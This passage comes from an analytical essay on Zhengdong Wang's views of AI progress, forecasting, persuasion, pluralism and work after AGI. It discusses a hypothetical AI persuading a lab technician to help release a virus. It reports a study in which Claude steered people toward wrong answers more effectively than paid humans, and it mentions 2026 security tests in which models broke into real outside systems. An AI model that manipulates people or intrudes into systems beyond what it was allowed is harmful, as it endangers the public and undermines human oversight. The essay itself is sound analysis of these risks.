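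Better methods do account for much of the progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. Larger training runs add a gain of four or five times a year, so methods would supply about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that most of the gain from methods came from changes that help far more at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This supports Wang, because a researcher with one small computer could have invented the transformer and seen little benefit.

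China is a useful test of how far methods can replace compute. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin Junyang, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimates that American compute may exceed China's by ten to a hundred times. With compute growing four to five times a year, that gap equals 1.4 to 3.3 years of growth. A Chinese lab that stays within a few months of its American rivals must be making up the difference by finding better methods or learning from its rivals' methods. Lin thinks engineers who are short of compute have to improve their algorithms and infrastructure together, while richer labs waste chips. Methods also spread quickly. In 2024 Wang quoted Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who thought that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up.

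Compute is therefore a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. Even a DeepMind paper, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), treats larger models and more data as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

### The recipe for conviction

Wang doesn't expect charts to convince anyone. He told Dahl that he was convinced by giving AI a problem he knew so well that he would notice if a model cheated, predicting the result, and seeing his prediction turn out wrong. It took him five years of such tests to become convinced. Albanie also thinks that people have to be shocked in a field they know too well to be easily impressed.

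A translator could try this with a poem that nobody has translated. She writes down which lines she expects the model to translate badly, then reads its version. Because she wrote her prediction first, she can't pretend afterwards that she expected the result, and she knows the language well enough to notice when a fluent translation is wrong.

Someone who keeps underestimating AI should raise her next forecast, even if she has no theory of why it improves. Several surprises in the same direction are much stronger evidence than one. If her forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, five in a row would all be too low only one time in 32.

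How far she should raise it is less clear. Her surprise may only mean that the test was narrower than she thought, which was also the doubt about AIME in 2024. She has also learned more about translation than about whether AI will run a company. People remember the predictions that failed spectacularly and forget the times when the model was as bad as they expected, and only people who were impressed write letters about becoming convinced.

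Benjamin Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't depend on one person's memory. He concluded in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that the public and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had been the furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count the companies had passed that by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

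So Wang's surprises were typical, and he was right to learn from them. But Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, so strong believers can overestimate progress. Eighteen months of rapid growth also can't show when it will end. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* similarly accepts that AI has beaten almost all older expectations but denies that this guarantees AGI on any particular schedule.

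People who study the same trends can still disagree by decades. In the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimate when AI will push economic growth above 5 percent a year. Matthew Barnett's median is 2035–2040, because AI has mastered one field after another as compute grew. His colleague's is 2055–2060, because AI still struggles with common sense and routine physical tasks. Moravec noticed the same weakness in 1998. He compared AI to a flood that would cover theorem proving long before hand-eye coordination, though he expected it to cover both within about fifty years.

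Wang's own forecast of AGI within his lifetime fits either date. He told Dahl that coming to believe this was the only change of timeline that mattered to him. Erdscribe gives his estimate as 8 to 15 years, which is much more precise than anything in Dahl's notes. Wang could still be right if growth in compute slowed sharply around 2030, because a lifetime allows for several more decades. That long span also makes his forecast hard to refute. He argued in the interview that sceptics will soon be proved right or wrong, but that can only apply to forecasts with nearer dates, such as a time horizon of several months by 2030.

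### Reception

Readers mostly recommended the letter without arguing with it. Dahl wrote that it "blew me away". *Two links* (2026), a short blog post, recommended it alongside Dan Wang's 2025 letter and said that anyone who followed all its links would have the most complete view of what was happening in AI. The blogger who quoted the passage on Simon preferred Dan Wang's letter. The investor at MBI Deep Dives, who suspected he was an "AGI atheist" or perhaps an agnostic, listed Zhengdong Wang's letter among the year's best, but it was Moravec's 1998 essay that made him wonder whether his disbelief was justified.

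## Risk, power and life after AGI

Wang expects AI to pass any test people can state, but he doesn't accept that this means a clever enough AI would always get its way. In the *2024 letter* he finds that idea in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* and Ted Chiang's "Understand", two stories about people whose intelligence rises far above normal. Readers can't follow such a mind at its height, so they have to trust that it is right. He thinks many real hopes and fears about AI depend on the same trust, especially warnings about superhuman persuasion, the supposed ability to talk anyone into anything.

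### Persuasion as an all-purpose step

Wang complains that persuasion can fill any gap in a story about AI disaster, and he calls the argument "a sort of appeal to God". Suppose an AI sets out to release a deadly virus but needs somebody to order the materials and do the laboratory work. The story then includes a technician whom the AI has persuaded. If a critic objects that the technician would refuse, the storyteller can reply that nobody can refuse so persuasive an AI. Persuasion makes the route to disaster sound concrete without explaining it.

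He admits that it may turn out to be right, but writes that for now he can stop engaging and stay unpersuaded. The reply is partly a joke about people who believe in irresistible persuasion and can't persuade him. It is also a real defence, since anyone can end a conversation with someone who is trying to persuade them. But people don't always notice when someone has changed their minds, and Wang concedes in the same passage that advertising works on him more than he knows.

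In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model already on sale when Wang wrote, with human persuaders who were paid more if they succeeded. About 1,200 Americans took part. Persuaders chatted with people taking an online quiz and tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it recommended wrong answers, which people chose 46 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for humans. Clark, who covered the study in his newsletter, thinks this is partly because models' wide knowledge helps them build convincing false arguments. He adds that people may be less swayed by a model's arguments after repeated exposure.

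So a model from 2024 could already out-argue people who were trying hard. That is still far from the kind of persuasion Wang was disputing. People rejected Claude's wrong answers more than half the time, even though only a quiz was at stake, and the technician would be risking prison and his life. People also had to stay in the conversation, so the quiz didn't test whether they could protect themselves by leaving.

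A bigger weakness of leaving is that it protects only the person who leaves. Wang is right that nobody has shown persuasion to be irresistible, but a dangerous AI could find accomplices without irresistible persuasion. If it wrote to 10,000 laboratory workers and one in a thousand agreed, it would have about ten.

### An infallible science of history

Wang also draws on Isaiah Berlin's essay "The Sense of Reality", which he reread in 2024. Berlin thought Newton had impressed eighteenth-century thinkers too much. Because a few laws describe the motion of every planet, these thinkers hoped to find a few more that would describe every society. But Berlin argued that each case in history "demands a lifetime of minute, devoted observation", as well as sympathy and insight. An expert on the French Revolution can't derive a formula from it that predicts how the Russian one will end.

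This argument is stronger against an AI that plans an economy than against one that persuades a technician. A planner forecasting a country's politics for fifty years would have to anticipate the choices of people who haven't been born, but an AI wouldn't have to do that to persuade one man on one afternoon.

Wang also thinks human behaviour is partly predictable. In 2024 he expected models to reproduce people's answers to social surveys. According to Dahl's notes on their 2026 interview, Wang went further, suggesting that much of human intelligence may prove more predictable than people had imagined. The two positions can both be right, because a group's behaviour can be predictable even when each person's isn't. For example, an insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones.

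### First-order and second-order effects

Wang complains that most science fiction shows a technology's direct effects but not its second-order effects, meaning how people and institutions adapt to it. In Arkady Martine's *A Memory Called Empire*, people can pass their consciousness on to a successor, yet the plot is an ordinary succession crisis. In *Star Wars*, one side has an army of intelligent droids while the other grows human clones and sends them to die, and nobody seems to realise that this has changed the galaxy for ever. He prefers Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, where artificial friends have reshaped how children grow up and what their parents worry about.

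He thinks the failure is understandable, because real companies make the same mistake. Apple and Microsoft advertised the personal computer as a way to make birthday cards before they realized its most important use would be spreadsheets.

According to Erdscribe, Wang makes a similar demand of real forecasters in the 2025 letter. He discusses a remark by the investor Peter Thiel about Elon Musk, who expected a billion humanoid robots within ten years but still worried about budget deficits. Thiel argued that so many robots would produce enough growth to take care of the deficits, so Musk hadn't thought his forecast through. The United States has about 170 million workers, so if a tenth of the robots went there and each did one person's job, the workforce would grow by more than half.

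Musk's two beliefs can be consistent. If he gives the robots an even chance of arriving, he has good reason to worry about the deficit in case they don't. Thiel's question is a stronger challenge to people who claim to be certain.

It also conflicts with some of Wang's own advice. He told Dahl that someone could take a year's holiday and come back to find a $20 AI subscription ten times more effective. If AI improves that fast, a year is also long enough for a company or government to gain a lot of power, which worries him.

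Even people who try to think ahead often fail. The Torment Nexus' *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?* describes a 2025 talk by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who recalled that people once discussed whether cars would be faster than horses and how much less manure there would be. They missed that cars would change the layout of streets and let people live far from their work. She expects AI to have such effects long before it surpasses people. A good cover letter used to show that an applicant wanted the job, because nobody could write a hundred of them. Now that a model can, employers may rely more on famous universities and personal connections.

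People can also imagine second-order effects that turn out to be small, so including one doesn't make a forecast more reliable. In pandemic writing on the Pulitzer Prizes website, Tufekci recalls fears that seat belts, helmets and condoms would make people reckless. Even when a few people did take more risks, she argues, the benefits were far greater than the harm.

According to Erdscribe, Wang doesn't want AI researchers to dominate the discussion of these effects, and calls on political scientists, economists, philosophers and artists to join in. He had already given a reason in 2024, writing that researchers aren't very good at philosophy and mostly want a clear score to improve. For example, they can tell a school which essays a model will soon be able to write, but whether pupils should still write essays depends on what education is for, which experiments can't settle.

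Wang thinks researchers should explain their work to the public. In Dahl's summary, those who consider storytelling beneath them shouldn't be surprised when society adopts gloomier stories. He is also impatient with people who resent the power of big technology companies, and tells them to "just get involved". A researcher at DeepMind can follow that advice more easily than a nurse whose hospital has just bought an AI system.

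### Liberty and competition

Wang dislikes infallible planners for political as well as literary reasons. In the *3 Body Problem* series, aliens can intercept every human message, so humanity gives four people unlimited power to carry out plans they keep in their heads. If one of them violates people's rights, everyone else has to assume this serves a plan they aren't clever enough to understand. Anyone who controlled a very capable AI could use the same excuse.

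His alternative rests on pluralism. "Maybe pluralism is just the most highly prized value to me," he told Dahl. For Berlin, pluralism meant that people have several genuine values, such as liberty, equality and loyalty, which can conflict and which no formula can rank. If so, even a wise and well-meaning ruler would impose one ranking on people who reasonably prefer another. A more intelligent AI wouldn't solve this problem, because it doesn't come from a lack of intelligence.

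According to Dahl, Wang worries more about malicious people misusing AI than about machines escaping control, and he sees the loss of individual liberty as a second-order and larger risk. Misuse could lead to that loss if, for instance, a terrorist designed a virus with a model's help and governments responded by reading everyone's conversations with AI.

Wang wants "a lot of competition" to prevent a serious concentration of power. If a single company supplied all AI, it could refuse to help an opposition party write its leaflets, but with ten companies the party could go to another. The history of printing offers some support for this. The Torment Nexus recounts that many scholars expected the press to strengthen the Church. But the Church didn't control every printer, and Martin Luther and other dissidents used the press too.

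Competition may be hard to sustain, partly for a reason Wang himself gives. If progress depends on compute and the largest training runs keep getting more expensive, only a few companies and governments will be able to afford them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI may also weaken Hayek's practical argument against central planning. A shop manager, for example, knows which regular customers pay late, and head office doesn't. If AI can record and analyse what she knows, head office may no longer need her judgement. Wang would then have to defend pluralism for the sake of liberty, even where central control was more efficient.

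### The case for slowing down together

Competition also makes misuse more likely, because a terrorist needs only one company to be careless. Suppose ten companies sell powerful models, and each has an independent 5 percent chance in a given year of releasing one that would help someone build a weapon. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 40 percent.

Rivalry can also make AI companies less careful. A company that spends three extra months testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each may cut its tests short even if all would rather be cautious. Clark describes role-playing games in which people pretended to develop advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete. Games are weak evidence about real executives, but Clark writes that the challenges match his experience at OpenAI and Anthropic.

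In 2026, AI models acted recklessly in several companies' security tests and broke into real outside systems. Dean Ball of OpenAI still thought things would probably go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He thinks that good odds require far more, including international cooperation with little precedent, and that people aren't doing even the minimum.

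In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for such cooperation in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. There may be some common ground to build on. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, reports that a Shanghai laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for safety and reached conclusions similar to those of Western researchers.

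If every company had to spend the extra three months on testing, none would lose customers by doing so. Such rules don't have to end competition, since airlines compete under the same safety standards. But a government that can block training could favour companies that please it, and the largest companies could press for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A pluralist could accept the safety rules and insist that courts be able to overturn the government's decisions. Wang's position needs some rules of this kind, because competition alone protects liberty better than it prevents misuse.

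### Work and meaning

Wang is more cheerful about work after AGI, which he now expects in his lifetime. He thinks that automating the tasks in a job doesn't automate the job. He told Dahl that managers have struggled to assess performance since the pyramids, and he imagines one asking, "How many rocks did you place?" That count misses whether a worker noticed a crack or kept the others in good spirits. When a tool takes over the part of a job that people can specify, the job shifts to the rest, such as judgement, purpose and the joy someone brings to colleagues.

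Even if that is true of jobs, it may be little comfort to workers. Suppose ten translators spend nine-tenths of their time drafting and one-tenth advising clients. If AI does the drafting, one translator can do all the advising, and the other nine lose their jobs unless clients want ten times as much translation. Wang expects people to want more of everything, including "even more niches" and "even more fiction", but AI could do much of that work too. Clark, in *Import AI 447*, describes a paper by researchers at MIT and elsewhere in which machines do the vast majority of tasks and people shift to monitoring and checking them. In that case the translator's job would re-form around the remaining work, as Wang predicts, but she might not want to do that work.

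His argument is stronger for things that people don't value mainly for their quality. Someone who asks a friend for her favourite ice cream wants to know what she likes, not which flavour a model would rank best. Wang extends this to writing, arguing that even if readers enjoy a machine's version more, they and the writer can decide that the human one counts because somebody spent part of a "short and precious life" on it. People already feel this way about a jumper their grandmother knitted, though a factory could make a neater one.

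This works only if readers know that a person did the writing, and Tufekci expects AI to undermine proof of effort. A grandmother's family can watch her knit, but a stranger who buys a novel may be unable to tell whether anyone spent a year on it.
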